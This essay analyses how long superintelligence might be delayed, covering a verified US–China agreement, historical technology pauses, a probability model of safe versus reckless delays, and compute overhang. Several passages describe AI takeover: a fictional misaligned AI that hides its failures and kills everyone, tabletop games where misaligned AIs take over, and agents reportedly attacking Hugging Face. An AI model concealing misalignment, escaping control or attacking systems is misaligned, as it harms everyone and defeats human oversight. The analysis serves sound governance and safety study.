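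Enhancing human intelligence would take a long time. A researcher who works on it thinks that changing the genes of embryos is quite likely to work within a couple of decades, but that enhancing adults looks much harder. The first children would then have to grow up, so enhanced researchers would be about 40 years away. One of Plan A's authors thought that raising average intelligence worldwide by three standard deviations, or 45 IQ points, was very unlikely even in 60 years. He or she also doubted that smarter people would be more cautious, since many of the people now racing to build superintelligence are very smart.

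*AI 2040* includes a shutdown option, Plan S, and treats it as a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A. It says the choice between the two may depend on how long one expects a deal with China to last and how hard one thinks alignment is. Someone who thinks top-human-level AIs could solve alignment within a few years should favour Plan A, because a long shutdown adds many years in which the deal could fail. Someone who doubts that people could safely use those AIs at all should favour the shutdown.

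Supporters of a long shutdown add that the world may improve during it. One of them compares Europe in 1926 with Europe today and hopes that the great powers might be as friendly in a hundred years as France and Germany are now. A second attempt at superintelligence would then involve much less rivalry. But Europe fought the Second World War in between, and an agreement that had to last a century might have to survive a similar war.

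### Would Washington and Beijing accept it?

Plan A assumes that the American government makes only good decisions, while China and everyone else pursue their own interests. It argues that China would agree because it shares some of the fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. One reader objected that this treats China as a single person. The plan might make the average Chinese citizen much richer while reducing the power of Xi Jinping and the officials around him, who would decide whether to sign. Another participant answered that if these leaders refused, they might lose the race and their power with it.

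The country that is ahead would find a tie harder to accept. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that inspections don't settle who keeps the lead, who sets the ceiling or how the two countries share the gains. Plan A would give China access to American algorithms and time to catch up. Those concessions make the deal attractive to China but may make it unacceptable to the United States. China would see a deal that preserved a large American lead as containment.

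The AI Futures Project answers that no American lead is safe in a race that nobody can control. That would persuade a president who believed that losing control of AI was likely. A reader of the group's announcement doubted that many politicians would think in these terms by 2028, or even see AI and China as one issue. Taking over the AI companies might be more popular, but the scenario leaves that option out. The reader also doubted that a government that took superintelligence seriously would leave it to private companies.

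Voters might supply some of the pressure. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. But Plan A would begin with a halt that sent technology shares down sharply, and voters who generally want slower progress might change their minds after losing money. One of the plan's authors concedes that it probably won't happen, because it depends on the American government abandoning its present course, but still expects it to become more feasible as AI affects more people's lives.

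### What inspectors can't decide

Even a perfect inspection only produces evidence that somebody has to interpret. Algorism, a project that promotes standards of conduct for people and AI systems, makes this its main criticism in an essay on Plan A. An official has to judge whether a discrepancy in the chip count is a clerical error or a sign of a covert project, and a regulator has to judge whether a company's safety argument is sound. The scenario's own account of how things might go wrong includes regulators who defer to companies and leaders who underestimate the risk because they want to succeed.

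The threat of having their chips destroyed if they cheat gives governments a reason to obey the deal, but it doesn't make officials honest about ambiguous results. Algorism recommends that leaders commit themselves to truthfulness and to repairing their mistakes. That seems a weak remedy, because officials who are more tempted to explain away a warning would be less likely to keep the commitment. Plan A provides for the rival's experts to examine the same evidence, which should work better, but wouldn't help if both governments wanted to hear that the next model was safe.

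Inspectors also can't see everything that happens inside a licensed data centre. One commenter noted that the plan gives precise targets for counting chips, such as being 99.99% confident of having verified 99.9% of them. It gives no comparable figures for how much forbidden research somebody could disguise as permitted work, although it acknowledges the possibility. A government might then know where nearly all of its rival's chips were and still be unsure how they were being used.

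Some readers doubt that anyone could safely stop AI development at the level of top human experts. One found it hard to believe that people who had lived with millions of such AIs for years could still choose whether to hand over power. An author replied that if guarded data centres couldn't contain AIs at that level, governments would have to stop at a lower one. Weaker AIs would then do the alignment research, which would probably take longer, so the agreement would have to last longer too.

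### The talks so far

American and Chinese leaders agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to begin an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University. In September, the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

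The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced in November that the dialogue between the United States and China on AI had begun. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They are also setting up a direct channel to warn each other about serious incidents. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He added that the United States would continue to restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

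None of these announcements limits how capable AI may become or lets either country inspect the other's data centres. Shared testing methods might eventually help negotiators agree on a capability limit, and a warning channel could prevent an accident from becoming a war. Plan A would need joint control of the chip supply, but the two governments are still opponents on that issue.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter from AI company employees, asked for an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan both signed it. The signatories wanted governments to have the option of a slowdown, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The tools would presumably include the monitoring technology that Plan A lacks.

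In August 2025, before any of these talks, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) gave a 17% chance that both countries would be party to a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development by 2030, and a 36% chance by 2040. Many treaties much weaker than Plan A would count. If such a treaty were as durable as the arms agreements, which had a 54–72% chance of lasting ten years, the chance that one would take effect by 2030 and hold until 2040 would be about 9–12%. Replacing the 17% with Alexander's 40% chance of a well-designed pause would raise that to 21–29%.

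## Have other technologies been held back for decades after they became possible?

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists about ten kinds of valuable technology that Grace thinks people have drastically slowed because of worries about safety or ethics. Few of these cases involved a treaty. In most of them almost everyone held back, but delaying superintelligence would require everyone to do so, because a single exception would end the delay for the whole world. The table therefore shows who went ahead as well as how long the technology went unused.

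| Technology | Feasible | First used | Who broke ranks | What the restraint consisted of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned babies | 1996, in principle | No confirmed case | Nobody, as far as anyone knows | National bans, medical ethics, danger to the child |
| Babies from edited embryos | About 2015 | 2018 | He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist | National rules and a call by scientists to wait |
| Recombinant DNA | 1972–73 | 1973 in the laboratory, 1982 as a medicine | Nobody known | A voluntary moratorium in 1974–75, then safety rules |
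| Biological weapons | By the First World War | First World War | The Soviet Union, soon after the 1972 ban | A treaty without inspections |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | 1945 | Nine states followed the first | Secrecy, then a treaty, inspections and alliances |

### Cloned babies and edited babies

Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Thirty years later, there is still no confirmed human clone. A company claimed in 2002 to have cloned a baby, but it never produced any evidence. Dolly's makers fused 277 eggs with adult cells to get one living lamb. Similar odds in people would have meant many failed pregnancies and probably some very sick children. Chinese researchers announced cloned monkeys in 2018, so the method can work in primates.

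International law played little part in holding back human cloning. The United Nations failed to agree on a treaty and settled for a non-binding declaration in 2005. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on whether the law might treat AI as a person, names human cloning as a red line that has held, but cautions that bans alone seldom stop a technology from spreading.

Restraint over edited embryos failed much sooner. In 2015 scientists first reported using CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen point, on human embryos. That December an international summit said that starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. The Future of Life Institute sets two very similar conditions for superintelligence, scientific consensus and public buy-in.

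Three years later He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. He didn't need a new invention or a large budget. A Chinese court found that his team had forged ethics documents. He received a three-year jail sentence in 2019 (Hunt, 2026, *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*). Apart from a third child from the same experiment, no further case has come to light.

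The restraint is under pressure again because the technology has improved. Hunt describes two new studies that used base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. Base editing caused fewer chromosome errors, but some embryos carried the change in only some of their cells. Both teams also found unintended changes elsewhere in the DNA. Amander Clark, a reproductive biologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, considered editing embryos a non-starter six years ago and now thinks it could become possible for treating disease.

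Seventy countries forbid making babies from gene-edited embryos. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* identifies three startups that had considered offering it. One has since closed, and its co-founder Cathy Tie started another, Origin Genomics. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that Origin is testing its tools on stem cells from donated embryos and hopes to persuade the world that the benefits outweigh the risks. The rules stopped births but let research continue, and that research is weakening the main argument for the rules. A safe-build requirement for superintelligence should end the same way if the safety work succeeds, but the prospect of ending it also gives companies a reason to announce success early.

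### A moratorium of seven months

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In July 1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to put off the experiments it considered most dangerous, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. Nobody is known to have defied the request. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The group still ruled out a few experiments.

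This wait corresponds to the safe delay for superintelligence, since it ended when scientists agreed on a safety standard and found that they could meet it. They could use sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that wouldn't survive outside, and tighten or relax the rules as they learned. The American government relaxed its rules within a few years as the experiments proved less dangerous than people had feared. By 1982 patients were using insulin made by modified bacteria.

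Asilomar shows that competing scientists can pause experiments for several months while they work out precautions, but it is poor evidence that they would have paused for 20 years. Many of them wanted to do the experiments themselves, and a request with no end in sight would have been much harder to accept.

### Weapons

The Soviet Union helped create the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned the development and stockpiling of germs as weapons. At about the same time, it was organising a much larger secret weapons programme, using a network of civilian laboratories as cover. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned how big the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia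 admitted to it in 1992.

For about 17 years, the treaty looked more successful than it was. The Soviet Union never used most of these weapons, which limited the harm. But building superintelligence in secret would end the delay even if no one used it.

Nobody held back the first nuclear weapon. Physicists discovered fission at the end of 1938, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August. Grace mentions that the physicist Leo Szilárd and others arranged to keep nuclear results out of circulation so that they wouldn't help Germany. After the war, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made much nuclear information secret by default. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), cites this law as a precedent for restricting AI research. But the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949,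 with help from stolen designs, so secrecy delayed the Soviet bomb by four years at most.

After that, restraint worked better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s, and today nine do. Matthijs Maas, who studies law and AI, estimates in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes. Ten succeeded, including South Africa's, though it later dismantled its bombs. States abandoned the others, roughly seven in ten.

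That is a good record for limiting the spread of a technology, but preventing the first superintelligence would require every developer to give up. If five developers each independently had a 70% chance of giving up, there would be only a 17% chance that all five did.

### Fifty-year pauses

AI Impacts has looked for cases that resemble the choice facing an AI company. It defines a "resisted technological temptation" in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* as one where somebody might have expected to gain a lot from a technology but passed it up because of harms that would mostly fall on others. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger investigated three:

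- **Geoengineering.** Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could cool the planet for $1–10 billion a year, with benefits of perhaps $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Scientists proposed it in 1974, and nobody has done it on a scale that would affect the climate.
- **Nuclear power.** Several countries stopped or restricted it at a cost of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year. American safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build.
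- **Human challenge trials.** Researchers test a vaccine by deliberately infecting volunteers. This might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but the first covid trial of this kind came after regulators had approved several vaccines.

In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa concludes that social norms can be very strong, especially when regulations back them up. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission, for example, might not survive the scandal. He adds that regulators have more reason to refuse than to approve, since people blame them when something they approved goes wrong and rarely credit them when it goes well. A regulator with these incentives could keep a safe-build requirement in force long after most experts were satisfied.

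Norms can also change quickly. Korzekwa reports that the number of papers on geoengineering rose more than 20-fold in the two years after one prominent figure broke the taboo on researching it. AI Impacts dates that break to 2006.

His biggest doubt is whether anyone had a strong incentive to pursue these technologies, since a technology can be worth trillions to the world but very little to whoever could build it. A cooler planet would benefit billions of people, but no company could charge them for it. Similarly, most of the benefit of cleaner air from nuclear power goes to people other than the plant's owner.

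Grace's examples have the same problem. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. But most of those people lived in places where a drug company couldn't expect to earn much.

Heninger argues in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that holding back a technology for decades is ordinary and doesn't require a world government. Most of his evidence is for global pauses of about 50 years. He thinks stopping innovation is much easier than stopping copying, because innovation depends on a few clusters of skilled people and money that don't easily move abroad. This suggests superintelligence would be easier to delay while nobody has built it, since there is nothing to copy. But several companies in at least two countries are close to the frontier, so regulators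 would have to stop more than one cluster.

### The cases nobody remembers

Maas thinks people underestimate how often restraint happens, because they notice the technologies that exist and the bans that failed but rarely hear about weapons that were designed and never built. For example, Edward Teller planned a nuclear bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas includes it among dozens of projects that governments considered but did not pursue. When people do hear of an abandoned project, they tend to assume that it would never have worked.

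But sometimes they are right. Nobody needed Teller's bomb when several smaller ones could destroy any target. Maas also includes the decline of electric cars in the early 1900s, which he attributes partly to drivers who considered petrol engines more masculine. Poor batteries seem at least as good an explanation. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them, but a government could not plan a delay of that kind.

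The bias can run in either direction. Histories of technology leave out successful restraint, while a list compiled to prove that restraint is possible will include inventions that few people wanted. Some apparent successes may also be undiscovered violations, as the Soviet programme was until 1989. Cloning and geoengineering are still on hold, so nobody knows how long those pauses will last. A simple average of these cases would therefore mean very little, and it is more useful to ask what the long ones had in common.

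### Why some restraint lasts

Four conditions explain much of the difference. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Technology | Gain from breaking ranks | Cost of entry | How visible the work is | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned babies | Small | Moderate, with many failures | Low until somebody announces a birth | Other fertility treatment |
| Edited babies | Small, mostly fame | Low for a fertility clinic | Low until somebody announces a birth | Screening embryos |
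| Recombinant DNA | Large | Low | Low | None for many uses |
| Biological weapons | Uncertain | Moderate | Low, because vaccine plants look similar | Nuclear weapons |
| Nuclear weapons | Very large | Very high | High | A nuclear-armed ally |

A technology is easiest to hold back when people have little to gain from using it. Few people want a clone, and couples at risk of passing on a disease can usually have their embryos screened instead of edited. When the gain is large, restraint depends on other conditions. Nuclear weapons spread slowly because enriching uranium and producing plutonium require big plants that inspectors and spies can find, and because countries such as Germany and Japan could rely on American protection.

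The conditions don't fully explain how long a technology is held back. Cloning and embryo editing have similar ratings, but human cloning has gone 30 years without a confirmed case, while embryo editing was held back for three. CRISPR was easier to use, but one man's ambition also mattered. When many people are able to go ahead on their own, the length of the delay depends partly on whether one of them is that ambitious.

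How long a technology is held back also depends on whether research stops along with use. Builders of nuclear plants were learning to make them more cheaply until about 1970, when opposition and regulation slowed construction. With fewer plants to learn from, nuclear power stayed expensive, which made it easier to resist. Research on embryo editing continued, and the temptation to use it grew. But stopping all research also stops the work that could show a technology is safe. Opponents of geoengineering say that nobody has shown it to be safe, and Korzekwa points out that they also oppose the experiments that might show it. A safe-build requirement that blocked safety research in the same way might never end.

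### How superintelligence compares

The profit and military power that AI offers are one reason to expect a short delay. Maas finds that restraint came more easily when a technology took many years of work, had an uncertain result, and produced nothing profitable along the way. AI companies, by contrast, can sell each model they build on the way to superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that mutual restraint is implausible because militaries want the same capabilities that make AI hazardous.

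Heninger counters that policymakers don't know AI will deliver the promised wealth, only that somebody is telling them so. That argument has weakened as AI has become more useful. Grace makes a stronger one: if a superintelligence would probably destroy everyone, including its builder, then building it brings no private gain, and no deep economic force pushes people to do it. A developer of superintelligence would be risking its own staff and their families, whereas He Jiankui's mistakes would mostly have harmed other people's children. But this risk will deter developers only if they believe in it.

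The cost of entry is the best reason to expect a longer wait, and Heninger too stresses how few companies can make the chips. A fertility clinic could not afford to train a leading model. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares AI chips to fissile material, which the great powers have long kept from terrorists. But the great powers had less success keeping nuclear weapons from each other. At the end of the Second World War, American and British teams tried to keep Germany's nuclear scientists and materials out of Soviet hands, but the Soviet Union still had a bomb within about four years. A finished AI model is also easier to steal than uranium, since a thief can copy it without taking the original.

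Large data centres are easy to see, but it is hard to tell what they are being used for. Korzekwa writes that a centre training a new AI may look much like one updating a search engine, while a nuclear plant is recognisable early in its construction. AI resembles nuclear weapons if inspectors only have to find the chips, but it is closer to biological weapons if they also have to establish what the chips are being used for, because equipment that makes vaccines can also make biological weapons.

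Weaker AI could provide many of the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence, as Plan A intends, just as screening embryos meets most of the demand for editing them. But it is a poor substitute in a military contest. A government that expected its rival to build superintelligence would not feel safe with anything less, and an ally could protect it only if that ally also had superintelligence.

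Korzekwa also warns that rules on AI may have no room for failure. Two nuclear plants are about twice as risky as one, so a rule that stops most plants from being built prevents most of the danger. But if a single AI system could threaten the whole world, rules as successful as those on nuclear power would not be enough.

On these measures superintelligence is most like nuclear weapons, which also offered a very large gain at a very high cost of entry. Nuclear history suggests that governments can keep most countries out for decades, but rivals never agreed not to build the first bomb. The United States started its bomb project because it feared Germany would build one first, and it continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Its scientists had also concluded that a test wouldn't destroy the world, whereas many of the people building AI haven't concluded that about superintelligence.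 The 50-year pauses are relevant if everyone able to build superintelligence comes to fear it. If even one capable developer thinks the danger is small, the three years before He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies are a better guide than the thirty years since Dolly the sheep was cloned. Scarce chips would keep the number of such developers low, however.

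## Which arrival dates follow?

The seven scenarios below combine different lengths of the safe delay and the reckless delay. The dates assume that superintelligence becomes feasible at the start of 2030.

| Scenario | Gap | Arrival | Conditions | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little safety work is needed | Near zero | 2030 | Existing methods already meet the standard | Safe, if the standard was strict enough |
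| A reckless developer builds | Months to 3 years | 2030–2033 | The research is unfinished and only a lead holds rivals back | Unsafe |
| A short pause succeeds | Months to 2 years | 2030–2032 | The research is nearly finished, and rivals are far behind or pause too | Safe |
| An agreement lasts about a decade | 8–15 years | 2038–2045 | Governments control the chips and AIs do most of the research | Safe, if the research finishes first |
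| Restraint lasts decades | Over 20 years | After 2050 | The standard is strict or the research slow, and limits on chips and research both hold | Safe in the end, after long exposure to other dangers |
| Restraint fails midway | 3–15 years | 2033–2045 | The agreement collapses or a covert project succeeds | Unsafe, and probably abrupt |
| Nobody ever builds it | Endless | Never | No method meets the standard, or people settle for weaker AI | No danger from superintelligence, and none of its benefits |

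The arrival date is a poor guide to the outcome. Superintelligence could arrive in 2032 after a successful two-year pause, or because a rival caught up and built it unsafely.

Meeting the safety standard doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. The AI Futures Project has run about 100 tabletop games in which people play governments, companies and AIs. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the project's executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, recalls a game where researchers had solved alignment, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

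### Four months in *AI 2027*

A few months can separate a safe outcome from an unsafe one. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Its competitors are three to nine months behind, and the leading Chinese company is about six months behind. In autumn 2027 OpenBrain finds evidence that its best model, which now does much of the company's research, is misaligned. From there the story has two endings.

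In the race ending, OpenBrain continues and has a misaligned superintelligence by about the end of the year. According to TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario could superintelligence arrive by 2027 and what happens next* (2025), the AI waits until there are enough robots, then kills everyone with a biological weapon.

In the slowdown ending, the American government pools the country's compute and puts outside overseers into OpenBrain. The company goes back to models whose reasoning people can read, and outside researchers join the alignment work. OpenBrain has an aligned superintelligence by about spring 2028, roughly four months later than superintelligence arrives in the race ending.

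The safe delay is therefore about four months, and the reckless delay is about six, or somewhat longer because China has fewer chips. If the alignment work had taken a year, the Chinese system would have arrived first. In the story, the Chinese system also becomes superintelligent and is misaligned, but by then the American system is more capable, and the United States negotiates a deal.

In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026), Mowshowitz calls the slowdown ending a "hail mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. He thinks the story turns out well only to show that a good outcome is possible in theory.

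Kokotajlo himself doesn't believe such a short delay would be enough for safety. "Most things take more than three months," he told 80,000 Hours, and he thinks alignment will probably take more than a year. Researchers may miss failures that a misaligned AI hides, and they may have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and restart a training run with a different design. Three restarts of four months each would take a year, and the rivals in *AI 2027* would have caught up by then.

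### The odds with two uncertain delays

A simple probability model shows how the two delays interact. It makes four assumptions:

1. Both delays start at the feasibility date.
2. Each has the same chance of ending every year, however long it has already lasted.
3. The two delays are independent.
4. Whoever builds superintelligence first settles the outcome.

If the safe delay averages *S* years and the reckless delay averages *R* years, then

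*expected gap = S × R / (S + R)*

*chance that safe arrival comes first = R / (S + R)*

*chance that the gap exceeds t years = e^(−t × (1/S + 1/R))*

Suppose the safe delay averages 20 years and the reckless delay averages 5. The safety research then finishes at a rate of 5% a year, and restraint fails at a rate of 20% a year. The combined rate is 25% a year, so the expected gap is 4 years. The safety research accounts for a fifth of that rate, so safe arrival comes first 20% of the time. The chance of a gap above 20 years is under 1%.

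The table gives the results for other averages. The last column shows the year by which there is a 50% chance that superintelligence has arrived, if it becomes technically possible at the start of 2030.

| Average safe delay | Average reckless delay | Expected gap | Safe arrival first | Gap above 20 years | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1 year | 1 year | 5% | Almost never | 2030 |
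| 20 years | 5 years | 4 years | 20% | 0.7% | 2032 |
| 20 years | 30 years | 12 years | 60% | 19% | 2038 |
| 40 years | 30 years | 17 years | 43% | 31% | 2041 |
| 5 years | 5 years | 2.5 years | 50% | Almost never | 2031 |
| 5 years | 30 years | 4.3 years | 86% | 0.9% | 2032 |
| 2 years | 30 years | 1.9 years | 94% | Almost never | 2031 |

Raising the average reckless delay from 5 years to 30, with the research unchanged, triples both the expected gap and the chance of a safe arrival. With the safe delay averaging 20 years and the reckless delay 30, the chance of a gap above 20 years is still only about 19%, because the gap is only as long as the shorter delay. That chance would rise to 50% if each delay averaged about 58 years.

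The second assumption strongly affects these numbers. Under it, a research programme that averages 20 years has a 5% chance of finishing in its first year, which is hard to believe if each idea depends on the one before. If the research instead takes exactly 20 years, the chance that restraint lasts long enough falls from 20% to 2% when the reckless delay averages 5 years, but only from 60% to 51% when it averages 30. In the 30-year case, the gap lasts the full 20 years about half the time. So if the research has a long minimum duration, weak restraint is almost useless, but strong restraint makes a two-decade gap quite likely.

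The same assumption also rules out the last scenario, in which nobody ever builds superintelligence, because restraint with even a small constant chance of failing will eventually fail. But restraint might become less likely to fail over time, for instance if inspections improve or people lose interest. If the research never succeeds and the rate at which restraint fails starts at 5% a year and halves every decade, the chance that it never fails is about 49%. Assuming that the rate keeps halving is very optimistic, because the technology usually gets cheaper.

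### Faster research and shared discoveries

Faster safety research makes the gap shorter and a safe arrival more likely. With an average reckless delay of 30 years, cutting the average safe delay from 20 years to 5 shortens the expected gap from 12 years to 4.3 and raises the chance of a safe arrival from 60% to 86%. Slow research and weak restraint, as in the second row of the table, also give an expected gap of about four years, but the chance of a safe arrival is then only 20%. A long gap is therefore the wrong goal for people who want superintelligence built safely.

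Some discoveries would affect both delays. An automated researcher that speeds up alignment could also help a reckless developer finish sooner. Suppose such a discovery cuts the average safe delay from 20 years to 5 and the average reckless delay from 5 years to 2.5. The chance of a safe arrival then rises from 20% to 33%, and the expected gap shrinks from 4 years to 1.7. If both delays were instead four times shorter, the gap would also shrink, but the chance of a safe arrival would stay at 20%.

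Very long gaps become more likely when safety research and reckless developers' work depend on the same uncertain discovery. Suppose there is an even chance that automated research works well, so that the safe delay averages 5 years and the reckless delay 1.25, and an even chance that it works poorly, so that they average 35 and 8.75. The overall averages are still 20 and 5 years, the expected gap is still 4 years, and safe arrival still comes first 20% of the time. But the chance of a gap above 20 years rises from 0.7% to 2.9%, because both kinds of work now tend to be slow together. The effect almost disappears when the reckless delay averages 30 years overall instead of 5.

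Restraint can also slow safety research. In one of the AI Futures Project's games, governments cut the compute available for AI development but couldn't see how companies used what remained. With so little compute left, few researchers could work with the models, and AIs couldn't do much alignment research. After a couple of years the world was hardly safer. A new administration then lifted the limits, companies rushed to superintelligence, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo remembers something like this happening about twice. In the model, a rule that doubled both delays would double the expected gap without improving the odds.

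### Why a pause might end abruptly

Those players might have been in more danger after the pause than before it. The chips and methods that accumulate while people hold AI back are called an overhang, and if restraint fails, developers can use all of them at once.

Tom Davidson makes this argument in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. He compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then builds huge structures of dry wood to study it. He admits the analogy is flawed, but asks how bad it would be if AI's final rapid improvement went ten times faster.

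In remarks to Lawfare, Kokotajlo guessed that ten times as much compute would make AI research about three times faster, and a hundred times as much about ten times faster. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that rate, it grows a hundredfold in just under four years. By these estimates, if going from automated AI research to superintelligence would have taken a year before a nearly four-year pause, it would take about five weeks afterward.

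The overhang has only a small effect on the arrival date in this example. Superintelligence would arrive after one year without the pause and after about four years and five weeks with it, so the four-year pause still delays it by roughly three years. The overhang does more harm by shortening the final stretch before superintelligence, which leaves governments and researchers five weeks instead of a year to notice a problem and react.

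McAleese adds that cheap hardware would let more organisations build superintelligence. Small organisations might have no safety team and would be harder for inspectors to detect. In the worst case, anyone with a personal computer could build it.

Plan A's main safeguard is the destruction of the new chips if the deal breaks down, which would return the world to roughly the stock of chips it had at the start. Each government would build its new data centres where the other could attack them, and both would have access to kill switches in all of them. Kokotajlo thinks using the switches would be less likely to cause a world war than firing missiles at the data centres.

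This would help, but I doubt it would fully restore the earlier situation. By then much of the economy would depend on those chips, and Kokotajlo expects governments to destroy them only as a last resort. A government that hesitated for a few weeks might wait too long. Destroying chips also wouldn't erase what researchers had learned, which they would have published under Plan A.

Another reply is that capabilities could still advance under restraint. Plan A raises them in stages, so people would gain experience with each level and the final jump in capability would be smaller. But chips would continue to accumulate during the long pause at the level of the top human experts.

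Governments could avoid more of the overhang by slowing chip production too. McAleese thinks this would keep the number of possible builders small without reducing the time for safety research. But he thinks it would be difficult, because chip makers have strong reasons to improve their products. He considers it more practical to let only trustworthy organisations use large amounts of AI hardware.

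The overhang is a stronger objection to restraint that fails before the safety research is finished than to restraint that lasts until then. In the model, restraint fails before the research is finished in 80% of cases when the safe delay averages 20 years and the reckless delay averages 5, but in 14% when the averages are 5 and 30 years. A government that expects its agreement to collapse early should therefore worry much more about accumulating chips than one that expects to finish the safety work.

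### How likely is anyone to slow down?

The AI Futures Project's scenario lists five options for an American president, from fastest to slowest. Plan D is to race. Plan C is to slow down by a few months without giving up the lead over China. Plan B adds measures to hold China back, from strict export controls to sabotage or military strikes. Plan A is the verified agreement, and Plan S is to shut development down.

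Plan A puts the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Kokotajlo raised his own estimate after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In the August 2026 Lawfare interview, host Kevin Frazier said it had risen from 15% to 18%, while Kokotajlo's estimate for Plan D had fallen from 30% to 20%. Plan A gained only 3 of the 10 percentage points that Plan D lost, so the remaining 7 went to other options. If the five plans cover every possibility, Kokotajlo's estimates leave 62% for Plans B, C and S together.

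Kokotajlo thinks that some slowdown is much more likely than not, but that it could easily last only a few months. Plan C would produce a slowdown of that length. Plan B might produce one of a few years if it seriously damaged China's AI programme, though it could also start a war. In the group's short stories about Plans B, C and D, negotiations fail because the United States won't let China verify American compliance with the deal.

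The United States could also slow down without China. Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had begun with domestic regulation, followed by an invitation to China to match it. He thinks this is more plausible and a better strategy, partly because AI research might become fully automated while the two governments were still negotiating.

Estimates from outside the group vary. Alexander's 40% for a well-designed American–Chinese pause is about twice Kokotajlo's figure for Plan A. The Metaculus forecast of 17% for any treaty by 2030 is close to Kokotajlo's figure, but it covers much weaker agreements and was made a year earlier. These are all judgements about an event with no close precedent, so the difference between 15% and 18% means little.

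An agreement would also have to last. In the discussion of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a commenter reporting the project's modelling gave about a 50% chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously weaken before 2040, and about a 10% chance that a covert project would reach the level of top human experts by then. If these two risks are independent and Plan A has Kokotajlo's 18% chance of beginning, the chance that it begins and reaches 2040 without either failure is about 8%.

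A 50% chance of collapse within ten years corresponds to an average of about 14 years before collapse. If somebody built superintelligence soon after the collapse, the average reckless delay would also be about 14 years. With an average safe delay of 20 years, the model then gives a 42% chance that safe arrival comes first and an expected gap of 8.4 years. With an average safe delay of 5 years, the chance is 74% and the expected gap is 3.7 years.

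Kokotajlo is more optimistic about Plan A than these odds suggest, but he puts the chance of total catastrophe under it at roughly 15%. That fits with a 50% chance that the deal collapses only if most collapses don't end in catastrophe, or if the 15% assumes the deal survives. He thinks people will more likely than not lose control of AI without such a plan. Overall, he thinks researchers won't solve these problems in time.
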